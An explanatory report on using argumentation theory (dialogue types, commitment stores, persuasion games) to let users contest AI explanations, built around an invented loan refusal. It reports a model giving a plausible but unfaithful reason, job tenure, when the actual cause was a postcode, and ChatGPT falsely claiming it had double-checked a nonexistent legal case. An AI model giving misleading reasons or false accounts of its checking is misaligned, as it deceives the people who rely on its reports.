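# Walton and Krabbe's dialogue types as rules for AI explanations that users can challenge

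## What are Walton and Krabbe's dialogue types, and what is a commitment?

Argumentation theory, a field on the border of philosophy and linguistics, studies how people put forward, question and give up claims when they reason with one another. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton and the Dutch logician Erik Krabbe sorted argumentative conversation into six types, including persuasion, inquiry and negotiation, and studied what a speaker has to defend and may take back. Their scheme is still widely used. In *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, Walton counted 1,701 citations of the book on Google by September 2017 and traced its use in law, medicine, education and artificial intelligence.

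AI systems that make or help make decisions about people often give a reason for the result. Often this is a one-shot rationale, meaning that it is given once and nobody has to answer questions about it. In a persuasion dialogue, by contrast, a speaker who makes a claim takes on a duty to give grounds for it or withdraw it if the other side asks why. Under such rules, a user could treat an AI system's explanation as a claim to contest. But the rules govern only what the parties say, and the stated reason may not be what produced the result.

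In an invented example used throughout this report, Ana applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's AI system refuses the application and shows her one line of explanation: "because you have been in your job for less than 12 months". Ana has been in her job for 8 months, so that is true. What she may say next and what reply she can expect depend on what kind of conversation this is.

### Six kinds of conversation

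Walton and Krabbe define a dialogue type by the situation that starts it, what each participant wants from it, and the goal the participants share. The table here closely follows one in *Structuring Dialogue Between the People and Their Representatives*, in which Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney condensed the six types from Walton and Krabbe's 1995 book.

| Dialogue type | Starting situation | What each participant wants | Shared goal |
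|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A difference of opinion | To bring the other side round | To resolve the difference by argument |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | To find a proof, or to knock one down | More knowledge, and agreement on it |
| Negotiation | A conflict of interests, with a need to cooperate | The best terms for oneself | A deal |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks knowledge | To gain, pass on, show or hide what one knows | To spread knowledge and reveal positions |
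| Deliberation | A need to act | To influence the outcome | A decision |
| Quarrel | Antagonism | To strike at the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers | An accommodation in the relationship |

The participants' individual aims can differ from their shared goal. Two people who argue over whether a car is safe each want to win, but the conversation still succeeds if one of them loses, because it has resolved their difference of opinion.

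An inquiry has no losers of that sort, because nobody arrives with a thesis to defend. Greenwood and colleagues give air-crash investigations as an example. An inquiry may also end by establishing that the evidence cannot prove the point. In a negotiation, according to Walton (1993) in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, a commitment is a sacrifice of goods or services that a negotiator offers in the hope of getting something comparable back. Negotiators are not trying to establish the truth, and some threats that would be out of place in an argument about the truth are acceptable bargaining tactics. In information-seeking, the party with the knowledge may want either to share it or to hide it. Walton credits quarrels with little beyond letting people vent.

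Descriptions like these leave room for doubt in particular cases, so Greenwood and colleagues rebuilt the scheme from the parties' starting positions, leaving out the quarrel because they considered it beyond rational discourse. For a single proposition *p*, each of two parties holds *p*, holds not-*p*, or has no view. If they hold the same view, they already agree. If one holds *p* and the other not-*p*, they have a disagreement that persuasion might settle. If only one has a view, the other can seek information, and if neither does, they can inquire together. When the proposition is replaced by an action, the case where neither party has a view becomes deliberation. Negotiation appears in their grids only when there are two actions and one party wants both done while the other wants neither, so that a compromise is possible.

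Their test cases are letters that citizens write to government about welfare benefits, and one asks a question close to Ana's, "why was I refused benefit?" They class it as persuasion because the writer thinks the office should have done the opposite of what it did. This assumes that the writer objects to the decision. Ana might equally be asking "why?" only to learn the bank's rule so that she can apply again in four months.

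The same "why?" can ask for an explanation or express doubt, and the answerer's duties depend on which is meant. Walton points out that there is no burden of proof when one party is explaining something the other does not understand. The explainer only has to give an explanation, if able to. A burden of proof arises when the questioner doubts that a proposition is true. So if a bank's software treats every "why?" as a request for information, it will never have to defend anything.

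Ana's dispute over the loan refusal is better seen as persuasion than as deliberation, even though it concerns what to do. Walton advises checking whether the people arguing are in a position to decide. Students who debate whether colleges should ban fraternities cannot ban any, so they are engaged in persuasion about an action. Ana is in much the same position, because the bank decides and she can only argue that it decided wrongly.

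Walton calls the types normative models, which real exchanges need not match, and Greenwood and colleagues think most human dialogues are mixtures of types. The list is also not fixed, since Walton's later table includes a seventh type, discovery, in which the parties look for the hypothesis most worth testing.

### A public record, not a state of mind

In all of these types, the participants take on commitments as they talk. The idea comes from Charles Hamblin, an Australian philosopher whose book *Fallacies* appeared in 1970. Walton and Johnson (2011), in *Editors' Introduction*, define a commitment as a proposition that someone "has gone on record as accepting". A person can be committed to a proposition without believing it.

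A speaker who must stay consistent needs a list of earlier statements to check each new one against. Hamblin called this list a commitment store and described it, in a passage that *A dialogue model of belief* reproduces, as "a running tally of a person's commitments". Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, found the same basic rules for updating the store throughout the later literature. Claiming or conceding a proposition adds it to the speaker's store, and retracting it removes it. Asking only "why?" leaves the questioner's store unchanged, because the questioner has asserted nothing.

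Hamblin deliberately chose to track what speakers accept rather than what they believe, though belief would seem the more natural choice. He found the word "believed" too psychological because it suggested mental states, while "accepted" referred to something people do with language. In *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, Mackenzie (2011), who joined Hamblin's seminar in 1968, connects this preference with Ludwig Wittgenstein and Karl Popper, who both opposed basing philosophical explanation on belief. Hamblin had been Popper's pupil, called himself a Wittgensteinian, and gave inner states no part in his formal theory of dialogue.

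Prakken illustrates this with a defendant who claims in court to be innocent but knows otherwise. The claim commits the defendant to innocence. The defendant's private knowledge does not enter the commitment store, and the prosecutor has to argue against the public position.

Computer scientists had their own reason to prefer commitments. *A dialogue model of belief* describes a rule that lets software agent A tell agent B something only if A believes it and can establish that B does not. But a programmer may have no way to find out what A believes, let alone what A believes about B's beliefs. Many AI researchers therefore moved to commitments, which anyone can check in the record of the dialogue.

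The notion of commitment is also convenient in Ana's case, because the bank can log everything its AI system has told customers without settling whether the system has beliefs. Hamblin wrote that a speaker's commitment store need not match the speaker's real beliefs, but that in general it will work approximately as if it did. This is a fair working assumption for people, since most people mostly say what they think and liars have to keep their stories consistent. It is not guaranteed to hold for a system that generates statements about its own reasons, and experiments are needed to find out whether those statements correspond to anything in the system's workings.

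### What a speaker has to defend

Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, which summarises and extends part of the joint book, distinguishes two kinds of commitment. If the other side can challenge a commitment, so that the speaker must then argue for it, it is an assertion. If not, it is a mere concession, which means the speaker is prepared to let the other side use the proposition as a premise but does not have to argue for it. Every assertion is also a concession in this sense, but not every concession is an assertion. The rules for retracting the two also differ.

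In Krabbe's example, Peter claims that the fine skating weather is holding, and Olga asks why. Peter asks whether she would agree that the almanac is right, and she says yes. If Peter then demands to know why she thinks so, he makes a mistake. Olga granted him a premise, perhaps on trust, but never offered to argue for it. Krabbe counts the demand as a subtle form of the straw man fallacy, which is attacking a position that the other person has not taken.

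Under these definitions, the bank's statement about 12 months goes into the system's store as an assertion, and Ana may ask for grounds. Her admission that she has been in the job for 8 months is a concession. The system may use it as a premise in its next argument, but conceding it does not oblige her to show what 8 months' employment proves about a borrower.

Walton and Krabbe divided the commitment store into a "light side" of explicit commitments and a "dark side" of hidden ones. Other people can only surmise the hidden commitments from the holder's background and conduct, and even the holder may be unaware of them. Walton's 1993 paper describes Smith, who has often told his wife that family comes before work. During a big negotiation, Smith gets a message that their young daughter is sick at day care, and he argues for staying in the meeting. His wife objects that he does not practise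 what he preaches. She infers from his actions that he is more committed to his job than to his family, despite what he has said.

Smith can dispute the inference. Walton tests for a suspected hidden commitment by asking the other party directly whether they hold it. Some of Walton's earlier formal games penalize a false denial. If a player denies holding a proposition that is on the dark side of their store, the proposition moves immediately to the light side, where the opponent can argue from it. This works in a game because the designer has written down the dark side in advance, but no such list exists for a real speaker. Prakken left hidden commitments out of his survey of the formal systems, on the ground that a commitment unknown to its holder is hard to model on a computer.

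### Moving from one type to another

People often switch from one kind of conversation to another partway through. This is a dialogue shift (Walton and Krabbe call it a "dialectical shift"), and whether it is legitimate depends on how it affects the conversation already under way.

In a common example of a legitimate shift, two agents deliberating about how to hang a picture work out that they need a hammer and a nail. One knows where to find a hammer, the other has a good idea where to get a nail, and they start to bargain over who will fetch what. The deliberation has turned into a negotiation. Walton thinks this shift helps, because if nobody is willing to fetch the tools, the agents have to find another plan. The negotiation takes place within the deliberation and serves its goal, which Walton and Krabbe call embedding.

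Walton's 1993 paper illustrates an illegitimate shift, from debate to quarrel, with an exchange in the Canadian House of Commons on December 19, 1989, about a proposed goods and services tax. John Turner, the leader of the opposition, went through the promises that the governing Conservatives had made about the tax. He then asked why the finance minister did not apply it to all the lies they had told in the last election campaign, since the deficit would then disappear overnight. The minister, Michael Wilson, replied that he had heard no question, only needless abuse. Walton sides with Wilson because, although Turner used the other side's commitments, which are the right material for an argument, he used them in a way that contributed nothing to the debate on the tax.

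Ana's case shifts from information-seeking to persuasion. She asks why the bank refused her, reads the answer and doubts it, and from then on the answer needs a defence. Prakken notes that information-seeking, deliberation and negotiation can all become persuasion once the parties find something to disagree about, such as whether a source is credible. Walton describes a formal model of deliberation that makes this switch explicit. When one participant asks another to justify a statement, the second must either retract it or enter an embedded persuasion dialogue and argue for it. The second participant can't just repeat the statement in other words, which is what a system designed only to supply information is likely to do.

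### Where an AI system's reasons come from

The system that refused Ana is a learned model. Training adjusted a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit many past examples, in this case old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. Nobody wrote in a rule to refuse applicants with less than 12 months in a job, so nobody can look up the reason for a decision as they could look up a clause in a lending policy.

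An explanation therefore has to come from a further step, and there are two common kinds. Large language models, which generate text, can write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. The model generates its answer with the trace as part of its input, so the steps can affect the result, although they may not record everything that did. The same model can also write an after-the-fact explanation once the output is settled, or a separate tool can work one out by studying how the model's outputs vary with its inputs. Ana's line of text is an after-the-fact explanation.

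An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives is what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. A faithful explanation can be implausible if the model relied on a detail that seems absurd to people. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is harder to catch, because a reader who finds the reason sensible has little cause to look further.

Ana's explanation turns out to be of the second sort. Someone later reruns the model on her application, changing one entry at a time. The model still refuses the loan when her time in the job is longer but approves it when her postcode is different, so her postcode was the reason for the refusal. The explanation on her screen described her employment accurately and gave a reason a cautious lender might well give, but it was not why this model refused her.

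The model's dependence on postcodes only loosely fits the idea of a hidden commitment. The reruns reveal it through the model's behaviour, much as Smith's wife inferred his priorities from his. But a hidden commitment is a proposition that Smith can admit or disown when his wife puts it to him, whereas the dependence on postcodes is a fact about how the model computes. Ana can ask the model whether her postcode counted against her, but the reply will be another generated explanation, and she will have no more reason to trust it than the first.

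## What does an AI system claim when it explains its own output?

The bank's explanation to Ana, "because you have been in your job for less than 12 months", contains three claims that she could dispute separately. The output claim is that the refusal is correct, which here means that Ana is too great a risk by the bank's own standard. The support claim is that the stated reason is true and supports refusing her. The causal claim is that this reason produced the refusal.

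Any of these claims can be true while another is false. The table starts with Ana's actual case and then changes the facts.

| What happened | Output claim | Support claim | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has been in her job for 8 months, which does raise the risk somewhat, but her postcode produced the refusal | Could be either | True | False |
| A clerk typed 8 months instead of 8 years, the model refused because of that entry, and Ana would have repaid | False | False | True |
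| The clerk made the same error, but the model refused because of Ana's debts, which really are too heavy | True | False | False |
| Ana's 8 months raise the risk and did produce the refusal, but her savings would cover the loan twice over | False | True | True |

In the last case, which is easy to overlook, the reason is true, relevant and faithful, but the decision is still wrong because other facts about the applicant outweigh that reason.

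Berman (2026), in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, a thesis on AI systems that explain their predictions in conversation, gives a human parallel to Ana's case. A social insurance agency rejects Oliver's application for sickness benefit, saying that he could do other jobs despite his condition. The caseworker actually suspects him of faking his symptoms, because he lives in a neighbourhood with repeated reports of welfare fraud. Berman calls the stated reason only an argument, since it may justify the decision but does not explain it. If Oliver proves that he cannot do other jobs, the suspicion remains. Similarly, Ana could wait four months, apply again with a full year in her job and get the same refusal.

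### A real one-shot rationale

In 2020 the Swedish Public Employment Service introduced an AI tool to help decide which jobseekers should enter a support programme called Prepare and Match. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (Berman, 2024) examines how the agency explained the results. A neural network trained on 1.1 million past profiles used 26 variables about a person, and data about their postal area, to estimate their chance of finding work within six months. The tool then combined the estimate with the length of the person's current unemployment and sorted them into one of three groups: too near to the job market, suitable for the programme, or too far from the job market.

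Caseworkers saw a recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors, and jobseekers could get a letter naming some of them. One letter named unemployment duration, unemployment history, city of residence and working time. Neither the list nor the letter showed in which direction a factor had counted. Berman imagines a 45-year-old who has been out of work for a year and whom the tool finds suitable. Age and unemployment might both have indicated a moderate distance from the job market, or one might have indicated "near" and the other "far", so that they cancelled out. One caseworker complained that they sometimes couldn't understand "what tilts the scale".

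The letter consisted almost entirely of a causal claim. It named factors that had "contributed to the assessment" but made no support claim definite enough to dispute. A jobseeker who doesn't know which way their city counted can hardly object that it should have counted the other way.

The causal claim had weaknesses too. The agency's template always put unemployment duration first, whatever its weight in the case. The agency ranked the other factors with LIME, an after-the-fact tool that only estimates how much each input mattered. Officials set the thresholds between the three groups partly according to available resources, and occasionally moved them. This could change a person's result, but the letter did not mention thresholds. Caseworkers signed the letters but had instructions not to edit the rationale.

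### Which type of dialogue suits which claim

The output claim and the support claim belong in a persuasion dialogue. The bank says it was right to refuse, Ana disagrees, and each can produce evidence that the other can check, such as payslips or repayment figures.

According to *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues*, people may judge a proposal by their own preferences alone when others try to persuade them to accept it. So if Ana wants the bank to reverse its decision, she has to argue from what the bank cares about. Her need for the money helps her case only if the bank gives weight to need.

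The causal claim is better suited to an inquiry than to a persuasion dialogue, because neither Ana nor the bank's staff know what produced the refusal. A persuasion dialogue can also end successfully with a mistaken concession. If Ana conceded that her short time in the job was the reason, her postcode would still have produced the refusal.

The bank asserted a causal claim when it wrote "because", so it should have to defend that claim like any other assertion. It can only do so with evidence from tests on the model, which means the persuasion dialogue needs to include an inquiry.

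Asking the model to confirm its own explanation does not independently verify it. *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (Bex and Walton, 2011) discusses a textbook exchange in which a bank manager asks Smith for a credit reference. Smith offers his friend Jones. When the manager asks how the bank can know Jones is trustworthy, Smith vouches for Jones himself. The reasoning is circular and becomes acceptable only if someone independent of both men vouches for Jones.

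Berman's thesis recounts how two American lawyers ran into a similar problem in 2023. They asked ChatGPT whether a precedent it had given them was real. It answered that it had double-checked and that the case was in legal databases, but the case did not exist. Ana's explanation can be checked independently against the reruns that changed one entry at a time.

Ana and the bank could negotiate what happens next, such as a smaller loan or a fresh application, because their interests differ there and offers make sense. They cannot sensibly bargain over whether her postcode produced the refusal.

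### Explanation is not on the list

An obvious objection is that Walton and Krabbe's six dialogue types do not include explanation. A new employee who asks a colleague how the photocopier works is not disagreeing or bargaining. Information-seeking is the closest type, but a person can have all the information and still not understand it.

In *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, Walton (2004) defines a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding from one party in a dialogue to another. He distinguishes an explanation from an argument by whether anyone doubts the statement at issue. "Cows can digest grass because they have the right enzymes" is an explanation, because nobody doubts that cows can digest grass.

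By this test, Ana's line is an explanation of the refusal, because nobody doubts that the bank refused her. It is also an argument that the refusal was right, because that is in doubt.

Walton sets out conditions for a successful explanation. The hearer asks about a fact both sides accept. The speaker knows something about it that the hearer doesn't, and has some grasp of what the hearer already takes for granted. The speaker then gives a chain of reasoning that leads to that fact. The hearer understands every premise and step, and so understands what was puzzling before.

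None of the success conditions requires the premises to be true or to state what caused the fact. Walton bases understanding on commitment, which, unlike knowledge, does not imply truth. Ana could therefore follow the bank's explanation perfectly and stop being puzzled even if it were false or did not give the actual cause. Only the condition that the speaker has special knowledge might rule out such an explanation.

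This gap probably reflects the technology Walton had in mind. The theory draws on expert systems, older AI programs that reasoned from a store of expert knowledge. Such a program could give a "trace explanation", a list of the inferences that led to its conclusion, so the causal claim was hardly in question. A learned model does not come with such a readable list.

Ana can still make progress by asking a more exact question. Walton points out that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, why he ate an apple rather than something else, or why he ate it rather than doing something else with it. Suppose the bank lent to a colleague of Ana's who started the same week on the same salary. If Ana asks why the bank refused her and not the colleague, her 8 months in the job cannot explain the difference.

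A hearer who says "I see" may not have understood. Walton later added an examination dialogue, which can test whether the explanation succeeded. An examiner could ask Ana what she expects to happen if she applies again after 12 months in the job. She would predict approval, and a rerun of the model would show that she was wrong. Here the fault would lie with the explanation, not with Ana. In Bex and Walton's more adversarial version, the questioner probes the explainer's account for inconsistencies, as a lawyer does with a witness, until the account holds up or fails.

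### Moving between explanation and argument

Bex and Walton's dialogue system has separate moves for the two meanings of "why?". A participant may request an explanation only of a proposition that both sides accept. A challenge, which asks for an argument, must target a proposition to which only the other side is committed. Where a "why?" could be either, the person who asked it has to indicate which they meant. Software that followed this advice would put the question back to Ana instead of choosing the reading that is easier to answer. (What it owes her after a challenge is a matter for the rules of persuasion.)

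The rules require the hearer of an explanation to reply either that they understand it or that they do not. Ana may understand the bank's explanation but not believe it, and neither reply lets her say so. To express her doubt, she has to move from the explanation dialogue into an examination.

Arioua and Croitoru (2015), in *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, work out a similar shift in detail. The explainer has a commitment store, and the hearer has a store of things not yet understood. A statement enters the hearer's store when the hearer asks for an explanation of it, and leaves when the hearer reports understanding it. After any attempted explanation, the two may stop to argue about one of the statements in it.

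In their example, someone explains why coal is black, and the hearer doubts a premise about the earth's great age. The hearer asks for a justification, gets two arguments and concedes the premise, and the explanation resumes. If the explainer loses such an argument and the dialogue then ends, the explanation counts as a failure.

This is close to what Ana needs, but it does not let her challenge the causal claim. She could challenge the statement that she has been in her job for less than 12 months, because that statement is part of the explanation. The link between that reason and the refusal comes from the explainer's own stock of explanations, and the shift does not let her dispute it. She could do so only if the system had to state the link as a separate premise, such as "your time in the job is what made the model refuse you".

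Arioua and Croitoru also do not allow hearers to take back a statement that they have understood. They acknowledge that people can wrongly believe they understand, but leave this out for simplicity. A bank could not reasonably hold Ana to her "I see" once she learned about her postcode.

They prove that an explanation dialogue must end if the explainer has finitely many explanations, each with finitely many parts. A language model may not meet this condition, because it can keep producing new reasons for as long as someone asks. They also leave dialogues that shift into argument for later work.

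### What people do when they explain

These models come from theorists' ideas about how explanation ought to go. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, started instead from transcripts of 398 explanation dialogues. The largest group, 145 dialogues, came from the US Supreme Court. The other sources, listed in *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2018), include interviews by journalists, question sessions on Reddit and conversations with chatbots. The researchers labelled each piece of text by hand, grouped the labels, and built a model of which moves followed which.

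In the resulting protocol, a dialogue can open with a question, an explanation or an argument. The explainer may ask for clarification before answering. The questioner can then acknowledge the explanation, ask a follow-up question or dispute what the explainer said. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, with its own counterarguments and acknowledgements, after which the explanation can resume. People in the transcripts moved back and forth between explanation and argument, which supports the theorists' view that the two belong in one model.

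Argument was nearly absent when one party was a chatbot. The chatbots were weak and included Eliza, a program from the 1960s, and entrants in a 2016 contest, one of which kept asking unrelated questions to hide its limitations. The lack of argument may reflect these weaknesses rather than a reluctance to argue with machines, so it is a poor guide to how people treat current systems.

Unlike Walton's model, the protocol has no examination stage. Madumal and colleagues treat the hearer's acknowledgement as enough because the people in the transcripts did not test one another's understanding. In the 2018 paper, they count this as a limitation and suggest that oral exams or lessons would have given different results. The protocol also has no commitment rules, since the researchers could not observe in the transcripts what speakers were committed to.

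They tested the protocol with 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes. A software agent predicted the opponent's plans, partly from where the opponent was looking, and a hidden human operator put the predictions into words. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, moves overlapped in ways it did not allow. The operator was following the protocol, so only the players could depart from it, which makes the result less impressive. The test did not measure whether the players understood the explanations.

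In one exchange from the test, the agent predicted that the opponent would build towards Houston. The player said the opponent was going to El Paso, and the agent agreed and gave a new prediction. Because the protocol had no commitment rules, the agent did not have to withdraw the Houston prediction or explain the change. If Ana's bank worked this way, it could agree with her objection, offer another reason and leave the refusal in place.

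### Information-seeking and deliberation as rivals

Some researchers use one of Walton and Krabbe's existing types. *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* models the user as someone who wants to find out what explanations a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, can give. In the paper's main example, the system identifies a beer as a Blanche because its colour is pale and its bitterness is low. The user can ask why, ask why the beer is not a stout, or request a definition, an exact range, or a different explanation.

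This works well when the system has the answer. The model is for rule-based classifiers that people can read, so the explanations can come from the rules that made the prediction. Ana's bank has no such rules. The paper also does not let users challenge the data behind a prediction, so a borrower could not object to a clerk's typing error.

Another problem is that when the user in the sample dialogue is "not quite satisfied", the system supplies a different explanation without defending the first. In a trial, users often asked for alternatives, and the researchers concluded that systems should offer a variety of explanations. Some of those users may have asked because they doubted the explanation they were given and had no other way to say so. A second explanation would not tell them whether the first was true.

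Deliberation could also fit, since many AI systems advise people who then have to act. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* shows that the choice of dialogue type can affect the outcome. In its example, three colleagues discuss where to eat in two versions, with the same facts and preferences in both. In the persuasion version, Harry argues for a Thai restaurant, answers the others' objections and wins them over. In the deliberation version, nobody has to defend an option. The three work out what matters to them as a group and choose an Italian restaurant because it is closer.

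Deliberation describes the exchange well when a loan officer treats the model's recommendation as one proposal among several, but it fits only users who are free to decide. The Swedish caseworkers had instructions to follow the tool's recommendation in most cases, and the jobseekers who received the letters had no say in the decision.

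## What must the system do when a user asks why?

When Ana doubts the refusal and asks "why?", the bank's system must give grounds for its claim or withdraw it. Since the 1970s, logicians and computer scientists have written such duties as rules of a game, with a fixed set of moves and a public record of what each player has said.

### Six moves

In his 2006 review, Prakken lists the moves that recur in these games under various names. In the table, C is the speaker's commitment store before the move and C′ is the store after it. The letters p and q stand for propositions, and S stands for a set of premises. The sign ∪ means adding to a store, − means removing from it, and ⊇ means "contains at least".

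| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's store | Usual replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim p | Asserts p | C′ = C ∪ {p} | why p; claim not-p; concede p |
| why p | Asks for grounds for p | C′ = C | p since S; retract p |
| concede p | Admits p | C′ = C ∪ {p} | None |
| retract p | Gives up p | C′ = C − {p} | None |
| p since S | Offers S as grounds for p | C′ ⊇ C ∪ S | why q or concede q, for each q in S |
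| question p | Asks whether the other side holds p | C′ = C | claim p; claim not-p; retract p |

Prakken gives no formula for "question", and the one used here treats it like "why". "Retract" is one of the replies to a question because a player who never held p can also use it to say so.

"Since" has ⊇ where the other moves have an equals sign because the games differ on how much an argument commits a speaker to. All of them add the premises to the speaker's commitments, and some add the conclusion too. Walton and Krabbe add the step between the two, "if S then p", even when the speaker leaves it unsaid. This version is the most useful for Ana. The bank's one-line explanation states a fact about her job but leaves out why that fact should count against her, and Walton and Krabbe's rule commits the system to the missing part.

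### Who has to prove what

Whoever makes a claim takes on a burden of proof, but doesn't have to meet it until somebody asks why. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) adds a second burden, the burden to attack, which passes between the two sides. When Ana asks why the refusal was right, the system is losing until it answers, and then she is losing until she responds. She can respond by questioning or opposing something in the answer, and never has to prove that the refusal was wrong.

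Prakken points out that "obligation" is a loose word here. Some games let a player ignore a challenge if the answer would be irrelevant, or postpone the answer in case it becomes irrelevant. Strictly, a player only has to make some permitted move on their turn. A bank's system therefore has to answer Ana only if its designers' rules permit no other move.

The burden of proof can also shift from one speaker to the other. In one of Krabbe's examples, Wilma says that the fine skating weather is holding, because the almanac says so. Bruce replies, "So what?", accepting that the almanac says it but questioning whether that proves anything. Wilma answers that he usually trusts the almanac and asks why he doesn't this time. Bruce now has to argue, because the almanac's reliability was a presumption, which Krabbe defines as a concession that nobody may withdraw without giving a reason.

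Ana's best reply to the bank is also "so what?" The bank could try Wilma's answer, saying that lenders generally treat a short time in a job as a risk and asking why Ana's case should be different. Krabbe allows that a presumption may hold throughout a field even if nobody in the conversation has agreed to it. But if the system could shift the burden of proof by calling its rule standard practice, Ana would have to disprove a statistical claim without the repayment records, which the bank has and she does not.

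Caminada's *On the formalization Socratic dialogue* describes another way to make the hearer do some of the reasoning. A politician promises tax relief. An opponent asks whether that wouldn't produce a budget deficit, whether a deficit wouldn't bring a fine from Brussels, and whether the fine wouldn't use up the money for tax relief. The politician agrees each time and ends up contradicting the promise. The opponent hasn't asserted any of these consequences, only that the politician's position leads to them. To avoid the contradiction, the politician has to argue against one of the steps.

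Caminada thinks such questions are fairest when both sides already accept the rule behind them, as two lawyers accept the principles of the same legal system. The lending standards bind the bank, but Ana never agreed to them. So she can fairly ask the system what follows from those standards, while the system has less right to ask her, "but doesn't it follow that you are a risk?"

### The permissive dialogue

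The permissive persuasion dialogue (PPD), one of two persuasion games Walton and Krabbe designed, suits people who want to discover and test each other's views. Prakken sets out its rules in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*. Before play starts, each side declares any assertions and concessions it already has. One player, Black, must have at least one assertion, and the other, White, moves first. The bank's system can play Black, since it has asserted that refusing Ana was right. Ana plays White and need not assert anything.

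In the first turn, each player must concede or challenge every assertion the other has declared. In each later turn, a player must reply to everything in the other player's last turn except concessions and retractions. If that turn contained an argument, the player must immediately concede or challenge each premise, including the unstated one.

In the next table, R stands for "refusing Ana was right" and T for "Ana has been in her job for less than 12 months". D stands for "borrowers with less than 12 months in a job miss more repayments than others". The arrow means "if … then".

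| Turn | Moves | Ana's store | The system's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Empty | R |
| Ana 1 | why R | Empty | R |
| System 1 | R since T | Empty | R, T, T → R |
| Ana 2 | concede T; why T → R | T | R, T, T → R |
| System 2 | T → R since D | T | R, T, T → R, D, D → (T → R) |
| Ana 3 | concede D; why D → (T → R) | T, D | R, T, T → R, D, D → (T → R) |

The system's first answer is the line that Ana saw on her screen. In her second turn, she accepts the 8 months and asks why they matter. The system now has to argue for the step from the 8 months to its conclusion. It cannot answer with payslips that prove the 8 months, because PPD forbids arguing for something the listener already accepts.

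So the system cites its repayment records. Ana is willing to believe them, but in her third turn she asks why a higher rate of missed payments among people like her justifies refusing her in particular. Her question is fair because a group can have more bad payers than average and still consist mostly of good ones.

Suppose she had conceded that last step too. Her store would then have contained T, D and D → (T → R). T → R follows from D and D → (T → R), and R follows from T and T → R. PPD requires a player whose commitments imply one of the other side's assertions to either concede the assertion or retract something that implies it. A user who politely says "OK" to every line may therefore find she has agreed to the refusal.

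Players also may not challenge their own commitments. If Ana begins to suspect that the bank has her starting date wrong, she has to retract T before she can ask why it thinks she has been there for 8 months. The rule stops people from accepting a premise and demanding proof of it at the same time.

Either player may also demand that the other resolve an inconsistency. Krabbe gives the example of someone who answers a question by saying "I never answer a question" and has to back down once the questioner points this out. The bank's loan to Ana's colleague gives her something similar to work with. Using "question", she can ask the system whether 8 months in a job is too short for any borrower, whether the colleague had also been there for 8 months, and whether the bank was right to lend to the colleague. If the system says yes to all three, its commitments conflict and it must retract one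 of them. (What else it would then have to take back is a matter for the retraction rules.)

PPD lets players ask such questions at any time, even about matters with no visible connection to the dispute. Walton and Krabbe accept that the dialogue may wander, and they rely on the players to cooperate. This freedom is useful because a questioner who has to announce the point of each question will seldom catch anyone in a contradiction.

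The game ends after a preset number of turns because a player can otherwise keep challenging almost anything. In one of Prakken's worked examples, a player becomes committed to a statement that is true by logic alone, and the opponent may still ask why. If Ana's dialogue stopped after her third turn, neither side would have won, because she wins only if the system retracts R and the system wins only if she concedes it.

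Walton and Krabbe's other game, the rigorous persuasion dialogue (RPD), is about what follows logically from the players' existing commitments. Players cannot retract a statement unless the retraction ends the game. Krabbe describes how an RPD can take place inside a permissive dialogue. If one player refuses to admit something that the other thinks their position implies, the other may demand an RPD on that point, and the loser must concede. Ana could use this if the system stated two lending rules that together qualified her for the loan but would not admit that she qualified.

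### What Ana cannot say

All of Ana's moves in the table are concessions and questions. Suppose she also has savings that would cover the loan twice. This is a reason to think the refusal was wrong, and she should be able to state it in reply to the system's argument. She can't do this in PPD because it has no counterarguments, and the only way to attack an argument is to ask for proof of one of its premises.

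The restriction comes from the logic behind the game, which is monotonic, meaning that new information never cancels a conclusion. If T and T → R are true, R is true, whatever else anyone learns. Most everyday reasons are weaker. For example, a short time in a job may normally be a reason to refuse a loan, but not in every case.

Prakken illustrates the difficulty with an argument about a car. Paul says his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has an airbag, but she has read newspaper reports of airbags going off without cause, so she thinks the car is not safe. Under PPD she must either concede or challenge the unstated step, "if it has an airbag, it is safe". If she concedes it, she has to admit that the car is safe. If she challenges it, Paul has to defend it, and the newspaper reports still play no part in the argument.

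When the rules allow it, Paul answers that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. He grants that they printed the reports but denies that the reports prove anything. This is an undercutting argument, which attacks the link between premises and conclusion. Olga's argument that the car is unsafe is a rebutting argument because it supports the opposite conclusion. Ana could rebut the bank's argument by pointing to her savings. She could also undercut it if she had moved from one branch of a company to another and her 8 months counted only from the move.

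Ana could partly get round this by asserting at the outset that the refusal was wrong and citing her savings in defence. She would then take on a burden of proof she did not have before. The dialogue would also contain two separate arguments, one for each conclusion, and no move for saying that one outweighs the other.

### When silence counts as agreement

An older game, which Mackenzie published in 1979, does let players make contrary claims, and it lets them claim nearly anything at any time. According to Prakken, its rules allow an exchange in which one player claims p, the other claims q, the first asks about r, the second denies r and the first retracts s.

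Mackenzie wanted his game to capture the principle that silence implies consent, but treating silence this way would do more harm in a bank. A claim in the game goes into the hearer's commitment store as well as the speaker's, and stays there until the hearer challenges it. When a player answers "why?" with a claim, the step from that claim to the conclusion also enters both stores.

So Ana is committed to the explanation as soon as the system answers her "why?". Her store then contains the fact T and the step T → R, though she has not replied. The game allows one move per turn, so she can challenge the fact or the step but not both, and the one she leaves unchallenged stays in her store for the time being. If she challenges neither and later asks again why the refusal was right, the system can point out that her own commitments imply it. She must then retract one of them or claim that the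 refusal was right.

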